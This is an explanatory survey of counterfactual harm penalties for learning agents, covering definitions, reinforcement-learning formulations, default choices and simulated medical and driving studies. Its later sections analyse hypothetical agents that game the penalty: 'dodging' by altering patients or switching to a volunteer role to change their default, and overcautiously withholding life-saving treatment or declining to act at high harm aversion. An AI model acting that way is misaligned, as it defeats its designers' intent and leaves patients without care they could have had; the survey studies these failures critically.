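# Perverse incentives created by counterfactual harm penalties in learning agents

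## What a counterfactual harm penalty measures

A counterfactual harm penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective, the score that training or planning is meant to raise. The term lowers the score when the agent leaves someone worse off than they would have been if the agent had followed a specified default, or baseline. The baseline may be a single action, such as doing nothing, or a whole policy, such as following a clinical guideline. A number λ, the agent's harm aversion, sets how much a unit of harm counts against everything else in the objective.

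Counterfactual harm penalties draw on a long philosophical debate about what it is to harm someone, and on models of cause and effect from statistics and computer science that give numerical answers to questions such as "would she have lived without the drug?" In 2022 two groups of researchers combined these into formulas for harm that a machine can compute. Penalising an agent for the harm it does is meant to make it do less. But a learning agent tends towards whatever behaviour keeps the penalty small, and some behaviour does this without protecting anyone. Which behaviour does so depends on the details of the formula.

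### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two drugs for it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that learns only from survival statistics cannot tell them apart. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because nobody who dies on it would have lived without it, whereas some of those who die on treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment.

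Counting those people requires a structural causal model. The model lists the variables in a situation and gives each one an equation that determines its value from its causes and from background factors, which the model doesn't explain. Only the background factors are random, and their values determine everything else. The model of the two treatments has three independent background factors. Half of all patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. An untreated patient lives only if she is robust. On treatment 1 she lives if she is robust or not resistant, and on treatment 2 she lives if she is not allergic.

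To model the effect of an action, the modeller replaces the action's equation with a chosen value and calculates the other variables. To answer a counterfactual question, the modeller compares two such runs for the same patient, with the same background factors. A patient who is robust and allergic dies in the run with treatment 2 and lives in the run without it. Such patients make up 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the total. The equivalent share for treatment 1 is zero, because no patient who dies with it would live without it, whatever their background factors.

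No trial could confirm the 10%, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. The survival rates alone allow any figure from 0 (no allergic patient is robust) to 20% (all of them are), and the 10% comes from assuming independence. One of the main objections in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique with nearly the same title, is that the definition depends on joint facts about two courses of events that nobody can observe together. The critique proposes "interventionist harm" instead, which trials can determine because it uses only averages within one course of events at a time. In this example, however, if survival is all that matters, these averages are the same for treatments 1 and 2, so interventionist harm cannot distinguish them.

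### Harm against a default

The count is based on a philosophical view called the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues use a number, the person's utility, to measure how well off she is. They compare the action with a default action, which whoever asks whether the action caused harm must specify.

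The definition of harm needs a default to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. For example, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Bob would have been happier if she had given them to him. Taken literally, the comparative account implies that Alice harmed Bob, though most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. If keeping the clubs is the default, the harm is zero. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has paid in advance, the natural default is to hand the clubs over, so keeping them harms him.

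Write a for the agent's action, ā for the default action, x for the circumstances and y for the outcome. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ under ā | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)),

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. The probability uses what the actual outcome reveals about the person's background factors: a death on treatment 2, for instance, shows that the patient was allergic. Taking the maximum with zero keeps only those cases in which the default would have turned out better. The benefit b has the same form with the subtraction reversed. Averaging h over the outcomes that a may have gives the expected harm E[h | a, x], which an agent can use before it acts. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1.

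Harm and benefit together account for the whole effect of an action on the person. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x],

or in words, that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. The proof is short. In each pair of actual and counterfactual outcomes, one of the two maxima is zero and the other is the size of the difference, so subtracting harm from benefit gives back the plain difference in utility, and averaging preserves this. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both come out 0.3 ahead of no treatment, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

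An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to extra harm as long as it comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. To break the indifference, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with the harm-penalised utility

V = U − λh.

An agent that maximises the expected value of V accepts one more unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 keeps its score of 0.8 and treatment 2 drops to 0.7. V applies to a single decision, and training an agent over many steps requires further equations.

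*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the comparative form. It compares two actions and counts an individual as harmed if the action that does better on average gives that individual the lower outcome. When an action's effects vary widely, many people can be harmed in this way despite a high average. Comparing actions in pairs can also produce an intransitive order, as *Counterfactual Harm* points out. A single fixed default avoids this problem because it gives each action one number, and those numbers can always be ranked. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) addresses the broader worry that a rational agent should ignore what did not happen, offering axioms under which preferences that depend on counterfactuals are coherent. It leaves the choice of utility to the decision-maker, so a coherent agent may still have a poorly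 chosen default.

### Why not simply penalise bad outcomes?

Penalising risk, which might seem simpler, does not produce the same caution. Richens and colleagues test this on an invented investor, Alice, who puts $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20. An agent that subtracts a penalty for variance treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them, and it never makes the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty. As its risk aversion grows, it chooses a smaller multiple and eventually cancels the investment, which costs Alice $20 on average.

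The harm-averse agent's default is the investment as Alice left it, and the agent is not penalized for the market's own swings. It makes the sure trade only when λ exceeds about 12. Below that value, it multiplies the stake by 20 because the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

One could also score particular outcomes as worse, such as a death on treatment 2 below a death on treatment 1. That works in this example, but Richens and colleagues prove that it cannot work in general if outcomes affect the person's utility and the agent has at least two options besides the default. They construct two worlds with the same outcome statistics for every action. The worlds differ only in which patients each drug saves, so that one drug does more harm in one world and less in the other. An objective computed from actions and outcomes alone has to rank the drugs the same way in both worlds, so in one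 of them it will permit a choice that does more harm for no gain in utility.

For any λ above zero, an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility never chooses an action when an alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, because the alternative would score higher. This guarantee applies to harm as the formula measures it, and it holds whether or not the default is sensible.

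Richens and colleagues apply their measure to a published dose-response model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with a dose of zero as the default. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduces the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. With λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. The dose-response curve comes from randomised trials, but the harm figures also depend on the assumption that a patient's individual response factors would have been the same at another dose, which the trials could not check.

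### Can the default be harmful?

If the agent takes the default action, the actual and counterfactual events are the same, so the measured harm is zero in any environment, whatever happens to the person. Richens and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and their critics consider it a flaw.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But the obvious default is the treatment that clinical guidelines prescribe, and if the doctor followed them, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues call this objection a misconception. They claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, and they liken the default to the control group in a trial, where a treatment has no measured effect if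 the control group receives it too. The default is a point of comparison, and choosing it does not imply moral approval. Comparing the medicine with no treatment would show the harm it did.

The reply is sound as an account of what the formula means. An analyst looking back at a death can consider one default and then another, but the designer of a penalty has to choose a default in advance. From then on, the default action adds a penalty of zero to the agent's score, and the score doesn't include the explanation of what that zero means.

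The same three critics argue this point further in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which they expanded in 2026. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so they argue that doing nothing would be preferable to treatment 2. This is right for an agent that only minimises harm, but for one that maximises U − λh it depends on λ. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so if treatment 1 is unavailable, the agent withholds treatment 2 when λ is greater than 3.

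### A default utility and an actual cause

The critics have a definition of their own. In place of a default action it uses a default utility d, a level of wellbeing below which a person can count as harmed. An action harms someone, according to Beckers and colleagues, if two conditions hold: the person's utility ends up below d, and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Beckers and colleagues then set the amount of harm at

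max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the better outcome in the comparison. The final figure is the largest that any alternative yields.

Their tipping example shows how the inner minimum caps the loss at both what was possible and what the person could expect. A restaurant bill comes to $100, a tip of 20% is customary, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d is 0.2. Alice has only $5. If she gives all of it, the waiter gets less than is customary but suffers no harm, because she could not have given more. If she gives $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 instead, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, even though the waiter would have preferred $30.

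The word "caused" in the definition has a technical sense. Under the ordinary "but-for" test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test fails in cases of preemption, where one cause forestalls another that would have had the same effect. For example, if Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body, the heart attack did not cause his death by the but-for test, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual cause fixes this problem by allowing the analyst to hold some other facts as they actually were while changing the suspected cause. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, since he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack is an actual cause of his death.

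Beckers and colleagues agree that doctors favour treatment 1 because it does less harm, but they calculate different amounts of harm. They take survival as the default utility and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% is the share of patients who die on treatment 1 but would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and four in five of those would have survived on treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).

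The 20% figure for treatment 2 needs more explanation. In the three-factor model, all of the allergic patients die on treatment 2, and four in five of them would have lived on treatment 1. By the but-for test, treatment 2 therefore harms 16% of patients, the same share as treatment 1. The remaining 4% are allergic, not robust and resistant to treatment 1 (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4), and they die whatever the doctor does. Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed because a fatal dose of treatment 2 must preempt the disease. They do not write out the model, but one patterned on the Batman case gives their result. In that model, a patient dies if either the drug or the disease kills her, and the disease kills her only if the drug has not already done so. When one of the 4% dies on treatment 2, the disease did not kill her. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the drug, she lives, so the drug is an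 actual cause of her death. On treatment 1 the same patient dies of the disease, and no fact about her case, if held fixed, would let her survive on another treatment.

On this measure, the whole difference between the two drugs comes from patients whom no available choice could have saved. Someone can accept this if they think being killed by one's doctor is worse than dying of one's illness. But it may seem odd to anyone who wants a penalty to protect people, because changing drugs lowers the penalty by four points while the same 4% of patients still die.

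The table compares the measures. The figures of 0 and 10% for the two treatments against no treatment come from Richens and colleagues, and the 16% and 20% in the last column come from Beckers and colleagues. Neither group reports the remaining harm figures, which follow from the three-factor model.

| Action | Survival | Harm, default no treatment | Harm, default treatment 1 | Harm, default treatment 2 | Harm as Beckers and colleagues define it |
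|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 16% | 0 | 20% |

When harm is measured against a default action, the default itself always scores zero. In the last column, none of the three actions scores zero, and withholding treatment scores by far the worst, which is an advantage if the measure is used as a penalty. However, this measure never counts an outcome at or above d as harm, so a lower d exempts more outcomes from the penalty.

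Richens and colleagues object that the rival measure counts harm where there is none. Treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would, and in medical usage it would be less beneficial than treatment 2 for some patients, not harmful to them. They say that in the simplest settings the rival measure amounts to their own with the harshest possible default for each patient, plus a cut-off at d. They also doubt that anyone could compute it for realistic problems. Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding whether harm occurred probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. But they expect most practical cases to have few variables, and they note that the but-for test, which is often sufficient, takes much less computation. Using that test on the two treatments would bring back the tie at 16%.

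An example from Beckers and colleagues raises a further difficulty. A self-driving car can swerve into a safety fence, which injures its passenger Bob mildly (utility 0.5), or do nothing and hit a stationary vehicle, which injures him severely (utility 0). Being uninjured has a utility of 1, which is also the default utility. Swerving counts as harm because Bob would be unhurt if the car had not swerved and had still not hit the vehicle. The quantitative formula puts this harm at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For doing nothing, the best alternative is the fence, so the harm is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The formula therefore makes the two choices equally harmful, and a car that only minimised harm would have no reason to prefer the fence. Beckers and colleagues do not draw this consequence. They do have a stricter notion of harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse and so does not count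 the swerve as harm, but they set it aside when they quantify harm.

Later work on AI has kept the division between the two camps. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sorts definitions of harm into causal and counterfactual ones. Neither camp gives a rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, and Beckers and colleagues write that reasonable people can disagree about it.

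### Dodging

When an agent switches from one course of action to another, its penalised score changes by ΔU − λΔh, the change in utility minus λ times the change in measured harm. The score can rise without any gain in utility if measured harm falls. Such a rise is called dodging if it leaves the affected people no better off.

Switching from treatment 2 to treatment 1 raises the score without changing the survival rate. This is still not dodging, at least for those who share the doctors' preference. The 10% of patients who were robust and allergic now live and others die of the disease in their place, which is the exchange the penalty is meant to produce.

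Suppose instead that only treatment 2 is available, and that the agent can first remove all patients' robustness, so that every one of them would die without treatment. With treatment 2, the allergic patients still die and the others still live, but none of those who die would now have lived without it. If the designer computes the default from after this change, measured harm falls from 10% to zero, and the score rises from 0.8 − 0.1λ to 0.8.

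## How the penalty is built into training

The formula V = U − λh scores one decision with one outcome, but a doctor who treats depression makes many decisions about the same patient. Each prescription affects how the patient feels this month and which treatments could help next month. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent for such problems. At each step, the agent observes a state s, such as the patient's symptoms and history, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward R, and the patient moves to a new state s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

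To define a harm penalty for such an agent, the designer has to choose a default action, where the default course of events begins, and how far into the future to follow it.

### Comparing one step at a time

In an appendix to *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens and colleagues add the penalty to the Bellman equation, on which many reinforcement learning algorithms rely. The ordinary equation defines Q(a, s), the value of taking action a in state s, as the expected reward for this step plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The harm-averse version subtracts harm from the reward at every step:

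Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λh(a, s, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(a′, s′)].

The first sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the second over the agent's possible next actions a′. The harm at each step is

h(a, s, s′) = Σ P(s* under ā(s) | a, s, s′) × max(0, R(ā(s), s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)),

where ā(s) is the treatment that standard rules prescribe for a patient in state s, and s* is a state she might have reached on it. This is the earlier definition of harm with one step's reward in place of utility. Richens and colleagues suggest using the equation to train an agent that chooses treatments for major depression, but they report no experiment with it.

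The equation compares rewards only for the current step. It does not compare what follows s′ with what would have followed s*. Later harm enters through Q(a′, s′), but by then the default starts from s′, a state the agent's own action helped bring about.

A hypothetical drug makes 80% of patients one unit of reward better off than the standard treatment would, and 20% one unit worse off. This example is not from the paper, but the results follow from the equation. If the effects appear in the month of the prescription, the expected gain is 0.6 and the expected harm is 0.2. Prescribing the drug then scores 0.6 − 0.2λ more than the standard treatment, so the agent stops prescribing it when λ exceeds 3.

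Now suppose the effects appear a month later. In the first month the drug and the standard treatment give the same reward, so the harm is zero. In the second month the agent returns to the standard treatment. The actual and default actions are the same, and both start from the state the drug left the patient in, so the harm is zero again. The agent prescribes the drug however large λ is. The losses still lower its total reward, but they count once instead of 1 + λ times.

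### Subtracting a harm rate from the data

Jingyi Li, Peng Wu and Chengchun Shi test a penalty with the same one-step comparison in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They penalise the harm rate, which is the probability that a patient in state x has a worse outcome under action a than under a reference action a′. If Y is the observed outcome, the agent's reward becomes

Y − β × HR(x; a, a′),

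where β does the work of λ. The penalty depends on how often patients lose out and ignores how much they lose, though a supplement gives a version based on the size of the loss.

The method learns from existing records in two stages. In the first stage, it estimates the mean and variance of the outcome for each action in each state. To calculate a harm rate from these estimates, it must also assume how one patient's outcomes under two actions are correlated, because this correlation cannot be determined from the records. It then subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from every recorded outcome. In the second stage, it runs fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly re-estimates the value of each action from the altered records. Because the penalty is already in the data, the learning algorithm needs no changes.

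Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with four patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but an average harm rate of 1/2. Surgery at the first step and medication at the second gives 18 + 11 = 29 and reduces the harm rate to 1/4. The figures imply that surgery leaves two of the four patients worse off at each step. At the second step, surgery adds an average of 0.25 per patient to the outcome but has a harm rate of 0.5, so a penalised agent switches to medication there once β exceeds 0.5. All four patients move to the same second state whichever treatment they receive first, so the example has no delayed effects that the penalty could leave out.

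The simulations are more informative because they include both outcomes for every patient, so the harm is known. In the simpler of two simulated worlds, with 1,000 patients and 20 steps, an agent without the penalty achieved an average discounted outcome of 2.304 with an average harm of 0.126. With the penalty, the outcome fell by less than 2%, to 2.264, and the harm fell by 44%, to 0.070. In the other world, where the equations are nonlinear, the outcome fell by about 10%, from 3.780 to 3.393, and the harm fell from 0.096 to 0.036.

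Which penalty produced the result in the simpler world is less clear. The main text gives β = 0.5, but a supplementary table lists the same figures under β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, that table has an outcome of only 1.712 and a harm of 0.043. Raising β to 0.9 made patients considerably worse off on average, with the outcome falling to 0.981, well below the 1.548 that random choices achieve, while the harm stayed at 0.043. The harm may not have fallen because the penalty depends on how often patients lose out, while the harm figure reflects how much they lose.

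Li and colleagues also apply the method to HIV treatment. The dataset contains 8,916 synthetic patients, each with 60 months of measurements, although the paper calls the data real-world. The agent chooses among four drug combinations, one of which is the reference. Without a penalty, it reaches an estimated outcome of 6.063 with a harm rate of 0.268. If a patient's outcomes under different drugs are uncorrelated, a penalty of β = 3 reduces these to 5.324 and 0.122, and β = 7 reduces them to 5.095 and 0.065. The treatments in the records do worse than the agent on both measures, with an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383. The harm rates are estimated with the same formula that supplies the penalty, so their fall shows that the agent responded to the penalty but is weak evidence that real patients would be safer.

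The reference can be a fixed drug or whatever an existing policy would choose in the patient's current state. The second option lets a hospital compare a new policy with its present one. The comparison still covers only one step, so the harm rate does not measure how the patient would have fared under the existing policy over later steps.

### Three placements of the default

Researchers who study side effects had already encountered this problem. A side-effect penalty applies when an agent changes its surroundings, whether or not the change hurts anyone, and it also needs a default for comparison. In the simplest version, the default is the starting state, which makes the agent responsible for everything that happens afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt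 carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches him.

A better default follows what would have happened without the agent's actions. It can be placed in three ways:

- **Once from the start.** A default policy, such as doing nothing, runs from the beginning alongside the agent's actual history. At each moment, the penalty compares the actual situation with the one the default policy would have reached by then.
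- **At every step, for the immediate outcome.** The default restarts from the agent's latest state, replaces only its latest action, and the comparison ends with that step. This is a stepwise default, and the harm-averse Bellman equation and the harm rate both use it.
- **At every step, with the future played out.** The default again restarts from the latest state, but the penalty also compares what follows from the agent's action with what follows from the default.

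Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt to show why the immediate comparison is too short. The vase breaks two steps later, when it falls off the end. Just after the agent acts, the vase is intact whether or not it is on the belt. By the time it breaks, the default has restarted from a state in which the vase was already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the agent is never penalized for the damage.

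They let both versions of events run on while the agent does nothing, which they call an inaction rollout. The vase breaks in one rollout and survives in the other, and the agent is penalized for the difference when it puts the vase down. Earlier work had compared the two rollouts at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues add up the comparisons over all later steps, with a discount.

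The three placements treat the invented drug with the delayed effect differently. The table shows the expected harm recorded under each if the agent prescribes the drug in the first month and returns to the standard treatment in the second. The figures follow from the definitions and ignore discounting.

| Placement of the default | Harm recorded in month 1 | Harm recorded in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
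| Once from the start | 0 | 0.2 |
| Every step, immediate outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Every step, future played out | 0.2 | 0 |

A default that runs from the start can detect a delayed loss, but only when the loss occurs, and training then has to trace it back to the prescription. It also keeps comparing the agent with a past that never happened, which under a side-effect penalty can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. A stepwise default removes that incentive by starting the comparison from the present state, but this also leaves out any damage the agent has already done. Simulating the future records the loss when the decision is made, provided that the model predicts it.

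The prediction also depends on what the agent is assumed to do next. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. An inaction rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after it opens the door, so the predicted outcome is a broken vase and the agent receives a penalty at once. Closing the door saves the vase but does not cancel the penalty. If the rollout followed the agent's own policy instead, an agent that always closes the door behind it would receive no penalty.

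Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If a driver on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for stepwise defaults, which assume inaction again from every new state. Running the default once from the start does not help if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for such tasks, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

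### A constraint on long-run safety

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) trains simulated vehicles using an expert-designed default of this kind, hard braking, and simulates the future from every state the vehicle visits. It defines harm in terms of safety violations such as collisions. A function g(s) is zero or negative when the vehicle is safe and grows with the severity of a violation. Training usually subtracts a weighted violation from the reward and raises the weight until the violations stop. But if a vehicle starts too fast and too close to a wall, no policy can prevent a collision, so the weight keeps rising and training becomes unstable.

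To avoid this, Vaskov and colleagues require only that the learner do no worse than the default policy μ. At a visited state s, they define harm as

H(s) = E[max(0, Gπ − max(0, Gμ))].

Gπ is the worst discounted violation on the learner's path after s. Gμ is the worst discounted violation if the default policy takes over at s and meets the same random events, such as the same patch of slippery road. Because of the inner maximum, the learner doesn't have to match the safety margin of a default that stays safe. Training aims to bring the largest harm in each run, averaged over runs, to zero. It adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, so the designer doesn't choose a harm aversion λ.

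Keeping the random events the same makes the constraint stricter than comparing averages. Suppose a road is icy half the time. On ice, the default has a violation of 1 and the learner has none, while on a dry road the reverse is true. Both average 0.5, so comparing averages shows no harm. H is 0.5, however, because on the dry road the learner causes a collision that braking would have prevented. This invented example has the same structure as the two treatments with equal survival rates. Vaskov and colleagues test a weaker constraint that compares averages at each visited state, and a still weaker one that also averages over all starting states.

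The learner cannot avoid the penalty by driving into a position where braking no longer helps. The default would crash from that position too, so H is zero there. But braking would have worked a moment earlier, and the constraint uses the largest H over the whole run. This safeguard depends on predicting both futures accurately. The program simulates the default for only four or five steps, which is 2.5 seconds for one of the vehicles, and relies on a learned estimate of what follows.

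The first vehicle is a rover that drives through a U-shaped corridor where the grip differs in each run. Its default is to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the middle. The second is a lorry that has to park a trailer of unknown wheelbase. Its default is to brake hard and hold the wheel still, and its safety function gives more weight to faster collisions. Vaskov and colleagues tested each method from 20,000 random starts. The default could not prevent a violation in half of the rover's starts and 22% of the lorry's.

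In the table, success is the share of vehicles that reach the goal safely, counting only starts from which the default would have stayed safe. Harm is the share of runs in which the learner does worse than the default. The last row shows an earlier method that penalises violations without comparing them with a default.

| Constraint in training | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Lorry: success | Lorry: harm |
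|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over starting states | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| Averages at each visited state | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Amount of counterfactual harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Direct Behavior Specification | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |

For the rover, constraining the amount of harm worked no better than comparing averages at each visited state, and only constraining the probability of harm did clearly better. For the lorry, constraining the amount of harm worked better than constraining its probability. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the lorry causes zero harm only if it brakes at exactly the maximum, which their learning algorithm rarely tries. The lorry results make the stronger case for counterfactual harm, because the learner trained on the amount of harm also had the fewest and least severe violations in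 absolute terms, which are measured without reference to the default. Even so, this learner did harm in 11% of runs, although the constraint allows none.

The default also limits how strict the constraint can be. From some of the lorry's starting states, the learner stayed safe where the default, braking hard with the wheel held still, would have led to a collision. The constraint would have allowed the learner to crash in those cases, as long as the crash was no worse than the default's. Vaskov and colleagues note that a default with evasive steering would leave fewer such cases, so a better default would also make the constraint stricter.

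None of these studies tests whether an agent learns to weaken the standard it has to meet. Vaskov and colleagues designed their default policies by hand and kept them fixed, and Li and colleagues used a fixed reference drug in their HIV experiment. In both cases the agent's actions affect the states from which the default restarts, but neither study reports testing whether the agent exploits this. The agent also has no one else to act through, because the patients are independent of one another and each vehicle is the only agent in its simulation. Vaskov and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work and suggest these may require parts of the rival definition by Beckers and colleagues.

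## Avoiding action and involvement

The default action always has a measured harm of zero, so an agent whose default is to do nothing can avoid the penalty by not acting, no matter how much good it could have done.

### Withholding the only treatment

Suppose a hospital has run out of treatment 1, so the agent must choose between treatment 2 and no treatment. If no treatment is the default, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent withholds treatment 2 when λ exceeds 3.

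Among 100 patients, 40 would die of the disease but live on the drug. Another 10 would recover on their own but die on the drug. The choice makes no difference to the other 50. Withholding the drug therefore leads to 30 more deaths than treating everyone. The 40 deaths from the disease lower the agent's utility but add nothing to its measured harm, because these patients would also have died under the default.

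In general, an action scores higher than the default by

E[b] − (1 + λ)E[h].

The agent acts only if the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. For treatment 2 the ratio is 0.4 to 0.1, or 4, so the agent stops at λ = 3. In their study of drug doses, Richens and colleagues set λ to 100. With that value and a default of no vaccination, an agent would withhold a vaccine that saved 100 people for every one it killed. They do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions.

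Setting λ to 4 tells the agent to count one death it causes as much as five it fails to prevent. Some people may hold that view about doctors, and an agent that follows it is arguably doing what its designer asked. But a designer could easily choose a λ that high without intending that weighting. When both drugs are available, any λ above zero makes the agent choose treatment 1, as intended, so even a very large λ does no damage. The size of λ matters only when no harmless treatment is available, so tests on wards that stock treatment 1 would not reveal the problem.

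Changing the default removes this incentive. If treatment 2 is the standard treatment and the designer makes it the default, withholding it has an expected harm of 0.4 and scores 0.5 − 0.4λ. Giving it scores 0.8, so the agent treats its patients at any λ.

### Declining the role

Whether standard treatment is a sensible default depends on the agent's role. *Counterfactual Harm* recommends comparing negligent medical decisions with standard clinical policy, and its golf club example uses different defaults for an owner and a shop clerk. By the same reasoning, the default for a passer-by with no duty to the patient should be doing nothing. An agent that can decide whether to become the doctor can therefore decide which default applies to it. The following example is invented, but its results follow from the definition of harm.

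Half of a group of patients would survive without treatment, 90% would survive with standard care, and 80% would survive with care from the agent, which is less skilled. Everyone who would survive untreated would also survive with the agent's care, and everyone who would survive with the agent's care would also survive with standard care. Nobody else is available to treat the patients, and the agent may treat them only if it accepts the post of doctor.

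If the agent accepts the post, its default is standard care. Of all its patients, 10% die who would have survived under standard care, so its score is 0.8 − 0.1λ. If it declines, its default is doing nothing, its measured harm is zero and its score is 0.5. The agent therefore declines again when λ exceeds 3, and 30 more patients in every 100 die. Declining would be right if a better doctor were available to take the post, but the agent's score is the same whether or not there is one.

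Now suppose the hospital also lets volunteers treat patients. As a volunteer, the agent can give the same care, but its default is to do nothing. No patient is worse off than they would be without treatment, so the agent scores 0.8. It prefers volunteering to the post at any λ above zero, although every patient has the same outcome either way. The agent is dodging the penalty by changing only the standard that its designer applies to it.

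The harm-averse Bellman equation allows this because its default action depends on the current state. If the state includes the agent's role, accepting or declining the post changes the default from the next step on. The decision has no immediate effect on any patient, so its one-step harm is zero.

A designer can remove the incentive by applying one default to the whole plan, including the choice of role. If the default is to accept the post and provide standard care, declining has an expected harm of 0.4 and scores 0.5 − 0.4λ, which is always lower than the score for accepting. If the default is to decline and do nothing, an agent that accepts and treats patients causes no measured harm and scores 0.8. Both defaults lead the agent to accept, but the second no longer compares its care with that of a competent doctor.

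### The paralysis argument

Moral philosophers have found a similar problem in the view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from two common principles. The first, the doctrine of doing and allowing, is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. The second, the harm–benefit asymmetry, is that the reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit. A harm penalty with inaction as its default builds both principles into an agent's objective.

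On this argument, even a drive to the supermarket can change who is born, because it slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. Everything the resulting person does, including any road accidents they cause, would not have happened without the drive. These effects multiply over generations, and nobody can predict whether they will do more harm than good, so it is sensible to expect roughly equal amounts of both. If harms count for more than benefits, that expectation weighs against the drive and almost anything else a person might do.

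MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A total below the average saves a life, any other total kills someone, and the person who rolls receives $1. Most people who think doing harm is especially bad would refuse to roll. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that such people should also try to do as little as possible in their lives. They consider this absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the principles.

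The formula for the harm penalty gives the same result. Suppose an action has a foreseeable gain of g and no foreseeable harm, and that its unforeseeable effects have an expected benefit of K and an expected harm of K. Compared with doing nothing, its score is

g + K − (1 + λ)K = g − λK.

If K is large enough, the agent does nothing, however large g is. Giving extra weight to benefits as well would cancel the λK, but MacAskill and Mogensen reject the corresponding moral principle. They imagine someone who can use a vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for another rescuer who can save five. If doing good counted for much more than allowing it to happen, the first rescuer should use the vial to save one person, which is plainly wrong.

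This problem affects an artificial agent less than a person who considers the whole future, because the agent's measured harm includes only the people and outcomes in its model, and a discount factor gives distant effects less weight. An agent that manages one patient's prescriptions for a year has a small K. But if a designer extends the model to more people and later effects to detect remote harms, K will also increase and the agent will become more passive.

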